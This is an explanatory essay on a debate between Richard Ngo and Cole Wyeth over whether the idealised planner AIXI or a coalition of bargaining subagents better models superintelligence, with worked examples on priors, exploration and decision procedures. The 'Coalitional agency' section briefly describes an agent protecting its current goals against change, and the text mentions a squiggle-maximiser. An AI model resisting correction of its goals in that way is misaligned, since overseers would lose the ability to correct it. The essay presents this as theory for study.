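# AIXI, Coalitional Agents and the Limit of Optimality: When an Ideal Bayesian Planner Is the Right Model of Superintelligence

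## The claim and the exchange it comes from

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve some goal, such as a chess program or a person. Researchers need an idealised model to reason about agents far more capable than any that now exist, and there are two competing ones. In the first model, the agent is a single planner with one set of beliefs and one goal. The purest example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically and which no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and plans for the greatest expected reward. In the second model, the agent is a coalition of parts with their own beliefs and goals, and its behaviour results from cooperation, competition and bargaining among them.

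Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the two models coincide for a perfect agent. He thinks the coalition is the better model for any imperfect agent, including a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, disputes this.

### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a father is planning to take two small children to a wedding by train. The fast route has two changes of four minutes each and gets the family there in time for lunch. The slow route is a direct train that arrives shortly before the ceremony.

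His beliefs are the probabilities he gives to possible events, here 95% for making each connection and 99% for the direct train running on time. His utility is a number for how much he values each outcome, say 10 for arriving by lunch, 8 for arriving by the ceremony and 0 for missing the wedding. Planning means working out where each course of action leads and comparing the results. The expected utility of the fast route is 0.95 × 0.95 × 10, or about 9.0, and that of the slow route is 0.99 × 8, or about 7.9. An expected-utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it books the fast route.

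The father still hesitates. The part of him that read the timetable thinks in terms of departures, platforms and minutes. Another part thinks in terms of tired children, pushchairs and crowded stairs, and has a bad feeling about the fast route. Each part is a subagent, meaning that it is useful to describe it as having its own beliefs and aims. A subagent's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. The second subagent can't say which number in the calculation is wrong, because none of them represents a pushchair, but it may still be right. If the true chance of making each connection with a pushchair is 80%, the fast route is worth only 6.4 and the slow one is better. The slow route is the robust choice, meaning that it still works out well when the father's figures are wrong.

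A planner with enough foresight would have accounted for the pushchair from the start, so the two parts would have had nothing to disagree about. Much of the argument between Ngo and Wyeth is about how capable an agent must be to plan this way.

### How the exchange came about

The two men argued in the comments under *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo's 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong. Bayesians, in the sense he attacks, hold that an ideal reasoner gives every proposition a probability and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Ngo objects that people reason mostly with models (of the weather, of a friend's character, of how liquids flow) and that a model can be more or less true without being simply true or false. He adds that the hard part of science is building the models. A Bayesian measures evidence in bits, each of which rules out half of the possibilities. Ngo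 argues that if every physics doctorate had supplied even one usable bit on how to unify quantum physics with general relativity, physicists would have had many times the evidence they needed to do it. He keeps Bayesianism as a special case, for situations so simple that somebody has already written down all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true.

Solomonoff induction, the formal method of prediction on which Hutter built AIXI, seems to escape this objection because it runs every computable hypothesis at once, so nobody has to invent any. Ngo responds in a parenthesis that the procedure is so unlike what a realistic agent can do that one should think of it as "a different thing altogether", which happens to reach the same outcome in the infinite limit. His later claim about AIXI and coalitions is similar in that the two agree at the limit, but this agreement gives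 little guidance before it. In an earlier post, *Against strong bayesianism*, he had already argued against letting an ideal of Bayesian rationality inform our view of less capable agents.

Ngo made remarks about the coalitional half of the claim at a Carnegie Mellon University conference on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. He asked Wyeth to post his objections to these remarks under the essay, and Wyeth did so at length. Wyeth does not give the year, but the conference was almost certainly *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, which the organisers planned for March 3–7, 2025, with 30 to 40 attendees. Their list of possible topics included resource-limited reasoning and reasoning across ontologies, both closely related to the dispute.

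Wyeth, a doctoral student advised by Hutter at the University of Waterloo, had already defended AIXI in a January 2025 post, titled as a set of rebuttals to nearly all criticisms of it. He warned that he had to reconstruct the claims he was answering because, as far as he knew, they did not exist in writing. In his reconstruction, Ngo argues that an agent needs subagents to be robust in hard domains, where it must invent new concepts. Ngo therefore wants to redefine an agent as a set of cooperating subagents, and concludes that AIXI is irrelevant to understanding agency.

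Wyeth first worried that if every agent consists of smaller agents, the division never ends, and one could just as well call a lump of matter an agent because its molecules "cooperate". He guessed that Ngo would stop the division at some level of simple parts. Ngo agreed, saying that it ends at subagents whose domains are so simple that they hardly need new concepts. His example is a subagent for picking up a cup. It looks about one second ahead, and its whole utility function is 1 if it has the cup within the second, 0 if it does not, and −10 if it knocks the cup over. Ngo is willing to call such a subagent a utility maximiser, but he doubts that the description fits the large, open-ended agent that contains it.

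### Ngo's claim as five premises

Wyeth had also attributed to Ngo the view that forcing all of an agent's subagents into a single ontology is unnatural and has significant downsides. Ngo called this point crucial and made the claim about AIXI to explain why. The claim consists of five premises.

1. A good enough planner accounts for every consideration and no longer needs robustness. Ngo's illustration is the chess engine Stockfish, which will play moves that go against every standard chess intuition because it has calculated so many lines that it can be confident of the move in that particular position.

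2. At that limit, AIXI-like agents and coalitional agents coincide. The limit in question is the limit of optimality, the idealised end point at which an agent's performance cannot improve any further. Ngo's verb is "converge", and he leaves open whether he means that the two kinds of agent would make the same choices, perform equally well, or work alike inside.

3. Short of that limit, an agent does better by keeping subagents with different ontologies and giving them all a part in the same decision. The father's bad feeling about the fast train is a small case of this. In Ngo's version, one subagent has come up with a clever and convoluted plan, and another cannot fault the plan in the plan's own terms but has rules of thumb on which it will fail. Merging the two ontologies would lose something. Ngo compares it to merging political factions, where the united party tends to neglect things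 that one of the old factions thought important.

4. The regime in which premise 3 holds includes significantly superhuman agents. Ngo is therefore not just describing people, or the AI systems of 2025.

5. AIXI becomes relevant again only when agents can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess. Ngo offers this as his opinion, and he places the point well past anything he would call superintelligence.

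A reader can reject some of the premises and accept others. Someone could reject premise 2, denying that the two pictures ever converge, and still use the coalitional picture for every agent that will actually be built. Someone else could accept the first three premises but expect precise planning to arrive early. That reader would reject premises 4 and 5 and consider AIXI a reasonable model of a superintelligence.

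In the same reply, Ngo called coalitional agency "an interesting philosophical hypothesis" that needs much more mathematics before it can be a theory of intelligent agents. He suggested that one way to get there might be to ask what form of coalition subagents would settle on, and under what conditions, if they could bargain over it.

### Wyeth's case

Wyeth starts from the purpose of agency. Evolution, which produced intelligent animals, and gradient descent, which trains AI systems by adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors, both favour agents that learn enough about the world to get what they need despite surprises. An arrangement of subagents that did not help the whole agent form accurate beliefs and pursue its goals would confer no advantage, so selection would not preserve it. He accepts that agents can contain subagents, especially if small heuristics and partial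 models count, but he regards them as means to the whole agent's goals.

In this account, AIXI is a standard of performance. Wyeth points out that theorists usually present it as a gold standard for agents, without claiming that real agents have the same inner workings. The fact that brains or neural networks are built quite differently is therefore no objection to it. To dismiss AIXI, Ngo would have to show that capable agents do not even approximate its performance, and Wyeth sees no reason to believe that.

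He also applies a strict standard for calling something a coalition. If neurons turn out to have some faint agency of their own but together carry out the work of an ordinary planner, the brain is an ordinary planner. The coalitional view has content only if the subagents are large enough, relative to the whole, to be meaningfully regarded as negotiators with separate objectives. Their compromises must also determine what the agent does, in ways that nobody would predict by treating it as an expected-utility maximiser.

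Wyeth gives two counterexamples to the idea that all agents are coalitions. The first is a basic chess program, which searches the tree of possible moves, assumes the opponent's best reply at each turn, and scores the resulting positions with a formula written by a programmer. Its beliefs and its goal are separate, and it has no subagents. The second is MC-AIXI-CTW, a cut-down version of AIXI that can run on a computer. It plans using a probability distribution over models of its environment and takes its goal from a single reward signal. It has learned a variety of games from scratch with very little tuning, and Wyeth asks how Ngo would explain that flexibility if flexibility requires subagents. Both are small systems in small worlds, so they count against Ngo's claim about all agents more than against premise 3, which concerns agents that must invent concepts.

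Ngo had cited animals, whose bodies consist of cells, as an example of agents made of agents. Wyeth answers that cells are small because a growing cell's volume increases faster than the surface through which it takes in food and gets rid of waste, which has nothing to do with robustness. He prefers the example of the Portuguese man o' war, a sea creature that is really a colony of small organisms, each specialised for floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing. A casual observer takes it for a jellyfish, and treating it as one animal works for most purposes. Wyeth expects the same of any highly optimised agent, because further pressure to perform turns its subagents into gears of one machine. Machine learning practice seems to him to support this, since the strongest game-playing agents are not ten different agents glued together. He concedes to Ngo that the AlphaZero family of game programs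 blurs the line between belief, goal and habit by combining a network that suggests promising moves with the search that calculates them, and that this clearly helps.

Ngo set aside the biology and the machine learning because he thought his and Wyeth's intuitions were too far apart to reconcile in writing. He partly agreed with Wyeth about stability. He accepted that coalitions can collapse into rule by one member, much as countries fall into dictatorship, but said that countries that do so tend to lose ground to those that don't.

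A short follow-up exchange under *Why I'm not a Bayesian* shows the disagreement more clearly than the long comments do. Wyeth asked what a coalitional structure could be for, if not to approximate an expected-utility maximiser. He suggested that Ngo might mean only that robust agents contain subagents but act, from the outside, roughly like agents with one set of beliefs and one goal, a model Wyeth found quite plausible. Ngo did not accept this reading. He suspected that one could define robustness that way in the limit, but said that nobody yet knows what it means for a realistic agent to act "approximately" like an agent with beliefs and a goal, because agents with beliefs and goals, as theorists now define them, cannot learn new concepts. Wyeth later came to doubt that Bayesian theory is complete, but he remained unconvinced that coalitions are the solution.

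### What each view implies for a forecaster

Suppose a superhuman AI system runs a shipping company and, while planning, finds a forty-step scheme with a calculated payoff far above that of ordinary business. Someone outside the company wants to know whether the system will carry out the scheme.

If Wyeth is right, the forecaster should ask what the system believes and what it is trying to achieve. If it believes the scheme will work and the result serves its goal, it will probably go ahead, whatever its internal parts. The forecaster can then learn about the system from theorems about AIXI, including those on where AIXI goes wrong, after allowing for the system's limited computing power. AIXI should also become a better approximation as systems grow more capable.

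On Ngo's view, the forecaster needs to answer the same two questions and also know which subagents have a say in the decision, what concepts each would use to describe the scheme, and how they settle their differences. The system might drop the scheme even if no part of it could find a mistake in the calculation. A more capable successor need not be any easier to predict from a single goal until its planning reaches the precision that premise 5 describes. Until then, the forecaster would be relying on a theory of bargaining among subagents that, by Ngo's own account, still lacks most of its mathematics.

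## AIXI and the senses in which it is optimal

Premise 2 of Ngo's claim is that AIXI and coalitional agents coincide at the limit of optimality. Judging it requires knowing what AIXI does and which limit Ngo means. Theorists have proposed several definitions of "optimal" for an agent that must learn about its environment while acting in it, and AIXI satisfies only some of them.

### How AIXI chooses an action

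In each cycle of interaction with its environment, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and AIXI follows the policy with the greatest expected reward over its lifetime. Reward serves as utility here, though *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the definition to agents that maximise other utility functions. The model also assumes that AIXI is outside its environment, which is impossible for a physical agent.

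AIXI is uncertain which program produces its environment, so it gives each candidate a weight based on the program's length. Each candidate reads AIXI's actions and prints percepts in reply. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. These are the probabilities of producing each program by flipping a coin for every bit. The weights make up the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Hutter added the actions and rewards.

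When a percept arrives, AIXI discards every program that would have printed something else. The surviving programs keep their relative weights. This is Bayes' rule in the simple case where each hypothesis makes definite predictions. AIXI represents an environment that involves chance as a large family of programs, each with a different sequence of chance outcomes written into it.

To plan, AIXI looks ahead through a tree of possible futures that branches in two ways. Where the next step is a percept, AIXI takes the average over the possible percepts, weighted by their probabilities. Where the next step is an action of its own, it takes the best one. For a lifetime of *m* cycles without discounting, its action in cycle *t* is

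$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-|p|}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The programming language is $U$, a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and $p$ is a program of length $|p|$ bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that print the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when AIXI takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The percepts before cycle $t$ have already happened, so a program that gets any of them wrong drops out of the sum, which is how the formula includes Bayesian updating. The reward still to come is $r_t+\cdots+r_m$. The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs stand for the choices and averages in the tree, and "arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. Other versions of AIXI discount later rewards, giving them less weight the further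 off they are.

A case with only three programs can be worked out by hand. Suppose a robot will run for ten days and charges its battery each morning at one of two stations, A or B. Its reward is the fraction of the battery it fills. Station A always fills half, unless the battery is broken. The programs differ in how station B behaves.

| Program | Length | Weight | Probability | What happens at station B |
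|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dud | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4/7 (57%) | Nothing, and the reward is 0 that day |
| Good | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/7 (29%) | The battery fills completely |
| Trap | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/7 (14%) | The battery breaks, and every later reward is 0 |

If the robot uses station A every day, it earns 5. Suppose it starts with station B instead. There is a 2/7 chance that the battery fills, in which case only Good fits the observation and the robot keeps using B, for a total of 10. Otherwise it sees a reward of 0, which fits both Dud and Trap. It then goes back to A for the other nine days, and earns 4.5 if Dud is true and nothing if Trap is true. The expected reward for starting with B is therefore 2/7 × 10 + 4/7 × 4.5, or about 5.4, so the robot tries station B on the first morning.

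If the robot had only three days to run, it would expect 1.5 from station A and about 1.4 from trying B, so it would stay with A. AIXI tries something new only if what it might learn is worth more, over the time it has left, than the reward it might lose by trying. It has no separate drive to explore.

### Optimal on average

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. It does not achieve the highest reward in every environment (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). For example, an agent that always uses station A earns more than the robot if Dud is true (5 against 4.5) and also if Trap is true (5 against 0). The robot does worse than this simple rule with a probability of 71%, but its choice is still the best on average.

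In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed defining an agent's intelligence as this same average, its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure, but only because the measure and the agent use the same weights.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy has this property. For example, an agent that never moves is Pareto optimal. Any rival policy must act differently at some point, and there is a computable environment that runs normally until then, after which it gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that stays still and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse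 in that environment. The same argument works for any policy, so Pareto optimality cannot distinguish good agents from bad ones when the set of environments is this large.

### Does AIXI learn to act optimally?

In pure prediction, the prior matters only at the beginning, and enough experience makes up for a poor one. If a computable rule generates a sequence of bits, Solomonoff's method makes only a finite number of mistakes in predicting it, and a change of programming language alters that number by at most a constant. The data keep coming whatever the predictor believes, so it eventually receives evidence against a wrong belief.

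An agent's data depend on its actions. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, in the sense that its estimate of the reward from its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy. This property, called on-policy convergence, doesn't help AIXI predict the consequences of actions it never takes.

Hutter's self-optimising theorem gives a condition under which a Bayesian agent learns to act as well as possible. Roughly, if there are policies that come to perform as well as the best one in every environment under consideration, then the Bayesian agent will too. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that these policies must succeed from whatever situation the history has led to, even if they did not produce that history. The condition holds for environments with a finite number of situations in which the agent can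 always get from any situation to any other, provided that it looks further and further ahead as time goes on. It can then investigate everything from scratch, because the time this takes becomes a negligible part of the future it cares about.

The condition fails for the set of all computable environments, which is the set AIXI considers. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The good door is on the left in one environment and on the right in another. No policy picks the good door in both, and an agent that picks the wrong one can never go back.

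#### How a prior can freeze AIXI's behaviour

The programs in the robot example had lengths of 2, 3 and 4 bits in some programming language. In another language Trap might take 1 bit, Dud 4 bits and Good 5 bits. Trap then has a probability of 84%, Dud 11% and Good 5%. Over ten days the robot's expected earnings are 1 if it tries station B and 5 if it stays with A, so it stays with A. It would do the same if it ran for a million days, because over a long life it tries B only if Good is more probable than Trap.

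Experience does not change the robot's choice either. All three programs predict that A fills half the battery, so each morning at A leaves their probabilities unchanged. If Good is the true program, the robot earns half of what it could for the rest of its life, even though its predictions about station A are right every day.

Leike and Hutter turned this into a theorem about AIXI. For any computable policy, however bad, and any small number ε, they build a universal prior that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy and gives reward 0 forever once it deviates. They call this a dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that deviating means reward 0 forever, and nothing it sees while following the policy can change that figure. It will therefore stick to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn an average reward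 above 0.01. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets only every third one right, AIXI will also get only a third right, which is worse than random guessing.

It is hard to rule out such priors by requiring a reasonable programming language, because "reasonable" is hard to define. The obvious test is whether a short program can translate between the suspect language and an ordinary one, but a dogmatic language can pass it. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the ordinary language on the dogmatic one takes only 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. The translation in the other direction has to include the chosen policy, so it can be short if the policy is simple. They also found a prior under which an AIXI with a fixed lifetime has no preference between any two actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single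 agent, but notes that the wrong prior can keep it from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

Wyeth does not think these results damage the theory. He thinks they show that the prior contains some knowledge, which is to be expected, since a concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another. AIXI fails to correct a bad prior because it judges the necessary experiments too risky, and he considers this caution sensible. He also points out that its mistakes can be corrected if someone shows it a history in which the feared action turns out well, since AIXI will learn from that history as it would from any other. The self-optimising theorem supports this point. As Leike explains, a Bayesian agent learns enough to act optimally if another policy explores for it.

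This is a good defence of AIXI's caution. A robot with evidence that station B destroys batteries should avoid it. The defence is weaker when the robot avoids B only because of the choice of programming language, since that choice is arbitrary and provides no evidence about batteries. Wyeth concedes that there may be more to say about which languages are natural.

#### Failures that no prior avoids

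Laurent Orseau proved that a milder version of the problem affects every prior, including sensible ones. In his example, one action gives a reward of ½ every time. The other starts a stretch without reward that lasts for almost all of the future the agent cares about. A Bayesian agent that kept trying the second action would learn to predict the loss, so it eventually stops trying. Another environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards gives a reward of 1 to an agent that keeps taking the second action. The Bayesian agent never discovers this, and from then on its value is exactly ½ below the best possible. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent has decided that its present strategy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worth the lost reward.

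An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment under consideration, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable one shrinks to zero over time. Orseau's result means that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Tor Lattimore and Hutter looked for agents that are, and in 2011 they proved that no deterministic policy can meet the strong version of this standard, in which the gap must close with probability 1. Leike stresses that their proof does not cover policies that choose at random.

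Something valuable may become available at any time, so the agent can never stop exploring. Each attempt must last long enough to reach whatever might be there, which takes an entire effective horizon. This is the stretch of future that carries nearly all the weight after discounting, and the agent wastes it whenever it finds nothing new.

Weaker versions are possible. Lattimore's agent BayesExp behaves like AIXI until it expects to learn more than a certain amount by exploring, and then it explores for a full effective horizon. If its horizon grows slowly enough, its gap, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. Leike proved a similar result for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. The robot with the fearful prior would pick Good about one time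 in twenty, and would then go straight to station B.

That would be fine if Good were true, but if Trap were true, it would break the battery. The definition would still count the robot as asymptotically optimal, because all of its remaining actions would be equally bad and so none would be a mistake. Leike reports Toby Ord's summary of the problem, that an agent in an environment with irreversible mistakes either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. The definition also ignores any finite period, so an agent could waste its first billion years and still qualify. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only criterion he examined that is both demanding and independent of a prior, but he does not claim that it is a good one, and he ends the chapter by asking what a good criterion would be.

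### Which limit premise 2 could mean

If the limit of optimality is the highest expected reward under a universal prior, AIXI reaches it by definition. But there are many universal priors, and each defines its own AIXI. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable policy and any margin, however small, some universal prior makes AIXI earn the same reward as that policy to within the margin, in every environment. The policy could be that of a coalition of bargaining subagents, as long as the coalition is computable and deterministic. Premise 2 is then trivially true, but so is the claim that AIXI coincides with an agent that does nothing. The premise has content only if Ngo specifies a prior, and the theory of AIXI does not yet supply a natural one.

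If the limit is asymptotic optimality, meaning optimality in the long run, AIXI does not reach it, but agents that explore more do. A coalition might also reach it without becoming AIXI, for instance because one subagent insisted on trying things the others thought pointless.

A third reading restricts the claim to environments in which no mistake is permanent. In some of these, the self-optimising theorem shows that a Bayesian agent with a suitable set of hypotheses and a growing horizon approaches the best possible performance. Any other agent that does so will match the Bayesian agent. Premise 2 is most plausible on this reading, but the reading leaves out decisions where an error cannot be undone, which are those for which robustness matters most. It also requires realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers.

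Under all of these readings, the two kinds of agent can still work differently internally. A computer could match AIXI's intelligence score to within any margin by storing AIXI's actions for the first part of its life and repeating one fixed action afterwards. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay, storing the first 459 steps is enough to come within 0.01 of the score. The computer would do no planning, though its table of actions would be enormous because it would need an entry for every history that might occur in those steps.

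### Versions of AIXI that can run

AIXI is uncomputable, since no program can carry out its sum over all programs. Leike showed that no program can even produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that is guaranteed to settle on the right one, because two actions may have almost the same expected reward and it may be impossible to determine whether they are exactly tied. There is a program whose guesses are guaranteed to settle on an action with expected reward within some small margin of the best. Its guesses improve the longer it runs, but nobody can tell from them whether it has finished. *From AGI to ASI* adds that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to raise measured intelligence steadily.

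Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a certain length and runs each for a limited time. It accepts a program only if there is a mathematical proof that the program does not overestimate how well it will do, and then follows the accepted program with the highest estimate. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated. He also found a universal machine on which no program ever passes this check, for reasons related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

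The approximations of AIXI that people have run consider a smaller set of hypotheses. The best known is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011 and which Wyeth cites as an agent without subagents. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) cites it as the example of a practical approximation. Instead of all programs, MC-AIXI-CTW considers a large family of decision trees, each of which predicts the next bit of a percept from a limited number of preceding bits. A technique called context-tree weighting quickly computes the weighted average of their predictions. To plan, MC-AIXI-CTW samples possible futures at random, concentrating on the promising ones.

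The same program learned noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. It also played a small version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating the pill that makes them harmless. Its predictions can go wrong when the relevant event happened further back than its trees reach.

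In that situation the agent is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is true, and more data will not necessarily help. Samuel Yang-Zhao, Kee Siong Ng and Hutter addressed this with a version of AIXI that accepts new models from a human expert while it is running. It weights each model by how well the model has done so far, using a variant of the Hedge algorithm. They tested it on controlling a simulated epidemic. The design bears on Ngo's complaint about learning new concepts, because the agent can use a new concept, but a person still has to think of it. The models do not form a coalition in Ngo's sense, because the agent weights them only by their predictions and uses them all to pursue the same reward.

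Other researchers have removed the planning. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching for the best course of action at every later step. It then takes the action that looks best, assuming it will behave as predicted afterwards. AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduced in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), neither plans nor models its environment. It uses universal induction to predict how much reward will follow each possible action, based on the reward that followed its past actions. AIXI uses the same method to weigh hypotheses about its environment. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally picks one at random.

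Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can come within any chosen margin of optimal performance in the long run. With the same settings, it also comes within that margin of the best expected reward under AIXI's mixture of environments. AIXI does not meet the first standard for any margin below a quarter. The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include a true one about its own future rewards, which depend on its own behaviour. Kim and Lee's construction for satisfying this assumption relies on an idealised oracle. They have also run experiments with a computable approximation.

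AIQI helps show what "converge" could mean in premise 2. It does no planning and has no model of the world, yet under Kim and Lee's assumptions its performance approaches the standard that defines AIXI. An agent can therefore approach AIXI's performance without working like it internally. The random choices that make this possible are dangerous in a world with traps. With a 1% rate of random choice, a robot that otherwise avoided station B would still go there about once in 200 days, and would either discover a good charger that AIXI might never try or break its battery.

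## What a coalitional agent is

Premise 2 compares AIXI with coalitional agents, which, unlike AIXI, do not yet have an exact definition. A coalitional agent consists of subagents that decide by bargaining what the whole agent does, and each subagent may itself consist of smaller ones. Ngo has developed the idea in two essays, one about how an agent's goals change as it learns and one about the rules subagents could use to make decisions together.

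### Goals as negotiators

The earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, starts from a worry about what goals an intelligent AI will end up with. Ngo had argued that AIs will systematise their goals, replacing many particular ones with a few that are simple and general. At the extreme, an AI would have a single goal that people would find pointless, such as filling the universe with copies of some small shape. Researchers call such an AI a squiggle-maximiser.

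But an agent also has reason to protect its present goals, since once it gives up a goal, it will see no reason to return to it. Protecting them becomes difficult when the agent's concepts change. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose highest goal is for his soul to go to heaven. If he stops believing in souls, he can drop the goal or turn it into something like avoiding torture while he is alive. If he insists on keeping it unchanged, he has to base his actions on more and more contorted hypotheticals in which God exists.

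Ngo models this tension as bargaining. He treats each goal as a subagent that understands its situation well enough to pursue its own interests strategically. These subagents bargain with the agent's drive to systematise, which is itself one of the agent's goals. Outside incentives, such as training, strengthen some subagents and weaken others, and affect how easily subagents can make binding agreements, without fully determining what the agent does.

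On this account, an agent's goals depend on its history. A simple subagent can keep its influence among much cleverer ones if it secured that influence early. Ngo thinks his own childhood goals have kept their influence this way. The squiggle-maximiser is the special case in which the drive to systematise has unlimited bargaining power.

Ngo concedes that all of this is speculative. Researchers disagree about whether whole AI systems understand their own situation, let alone parts of them. He also sees no obvious way to make agreements binding inside an agent, because a later self could break a promise made by an earlier, more ignorant self. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can't expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. Whether this is enough to hold a coalition together is one of the main questions he wants the research to answer.

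### Bargaining over procedures

In March 2025 Ngo approached the idea from two existing theories of agency. Expected-utility theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, although an agent expresses both in the same concepts and both change when the concepts do. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, unites the two by treating a goal as a prediction so firm that the agent acts to make it true. Ngo thinks active inference lacks an account of how conflicting goals interact strategically, and he wants coalitional agency to supply one. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. Stricter standards of consistency give smaller clusters, which can range from a person's beliefs and desires about one object to an entire ideology.

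Subagents that want to work together can't foresee every situation, so they can't agree in advance on what to do in each one. Ngo therefore has them bargain over a procedure for making decisions. They can't inspect each other's utilities, so the procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each subagent does best by being honest and following the rules. A very simple procedure would give each subagent sole control over one type of decision. Ngo's fuller proposal uses a market to form beliefs, an auction to choose plans and a vote to settle values.

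#### A market for beliefs

Averaging the subagents' predictions, with more weight for the more confident ones, would let a subagent gain influence by exaggerating its confidence. In a prediction market, it has to back its confidence with money.

Suppose the father planning the train journey to the wedding has two subagents that trade a contract paying 1 if the family makes the first connection. His timetable subagent puts the chance at 95% and his pushchair subagent at 80%. If they have equal funds and each bets to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, the price settles at 0.875, halfway between their estimates. If the family then misses the connection, the timetable subagent is left with 20% of the money and the pushchair subagent with 80%, so the next contract of this kind trades at 0.83.

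Bayes' rule would give the same weights to two hypotheses that started out equally probable and made these predictions. In this simple case the market makes the same forecasts as a single Bayesian, which gives premise 2 some support. But a Bayesian hypothesis has to predict everything the agent observes, whereas a trader can stay out of markets it knows nothing about. Ngo's model for this part is Garrabrant induction, which describes reasoning as a market whose traders can also profit by correcting logical inconsistencies in the prices. Wyeth has since said he sees advantages in methods that use partial experts like these traders.

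#### An auction for plans

A subagent can profit from predicting any single part of a complex plan, but carrying out the plan requires control over all the parts. Ngo therefore wants subagents to bid for the right to act. He takes the mechanism from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), where the bidders are hypotheses about how to act. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The highest bidder determines the action, pays what it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth.

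Suppose that hypothesis A always promises 0.9 and delivers 0.4, while B promises 0.6 and delivers 0.6. Both start with a wealth of 2. A wins the first three auctions and loses 0.5 each time. It then has 0.5 left and can't outbid B, which wins the fourth auction and breaks even. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so A can eventually afford another trial. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so the agent never permanently stops testing any of them.

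Oesterheld and colleagues designed this theory for agents with limited computing power. For example, an agent might have to choose between a guaranteed payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to a very distant binary digit of π. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should work out the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. An auction-type agent that faces a long series of such choices learns to take the 0.6 if it can't predict the digits better than chance. More generally, if one option guarantees some payoff and the agent can efficiently identify that option, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run.

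The theory only partly fits Ngo's purpose. It considers only the immediate reward from each decision, so it does not cover the shipping company's forty-step scheme. Its hypotheses also compete for one common reward and have no values of their own. Ngo is right that a rational subagent will never bid more than it expects to receive, but it may well bid less. B could have won the fourth auction by bidding 0.51 and kept the other 0.09. Strategic bidders therefore have a reason to understate their expectations, so the auction is not fully incentive-compatible.

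#### A vote on values

Markets and auctions rely on observable results, but no later observation shows which values were correct. Ngo suggests a random ballot, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord had proposed for a "parliament" of moral views. Each subagent votes for an option, and a random draw picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. A subagent acting alone has no reason to vote for anything but its favourite.

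Ngo likes this rule because it encourages compromise. Suppose two subagents in the shipping company's AI have half the votes each, and one cares about profit while the other cares about the crew's safety. Each values its own favourite plan at 1 and the other's at 0, so each expects 0.5 from the draw. If both value a third plan at 0.7, they both gain by agreeing to vote for it.

Each subagent would gain even more by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. If the profit subagent went back to its favourite, for example, it would expect 0.85 and the safety subagent only 0.35. The compromise therefore depends on binding agreements, the problem Ngo's earlier essay left open. He also notes that the rule is vulnerable to threats, since a subagent can adopt an extreme position at the outset to win larger concessions.

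#### The coalitional agency hypothesis

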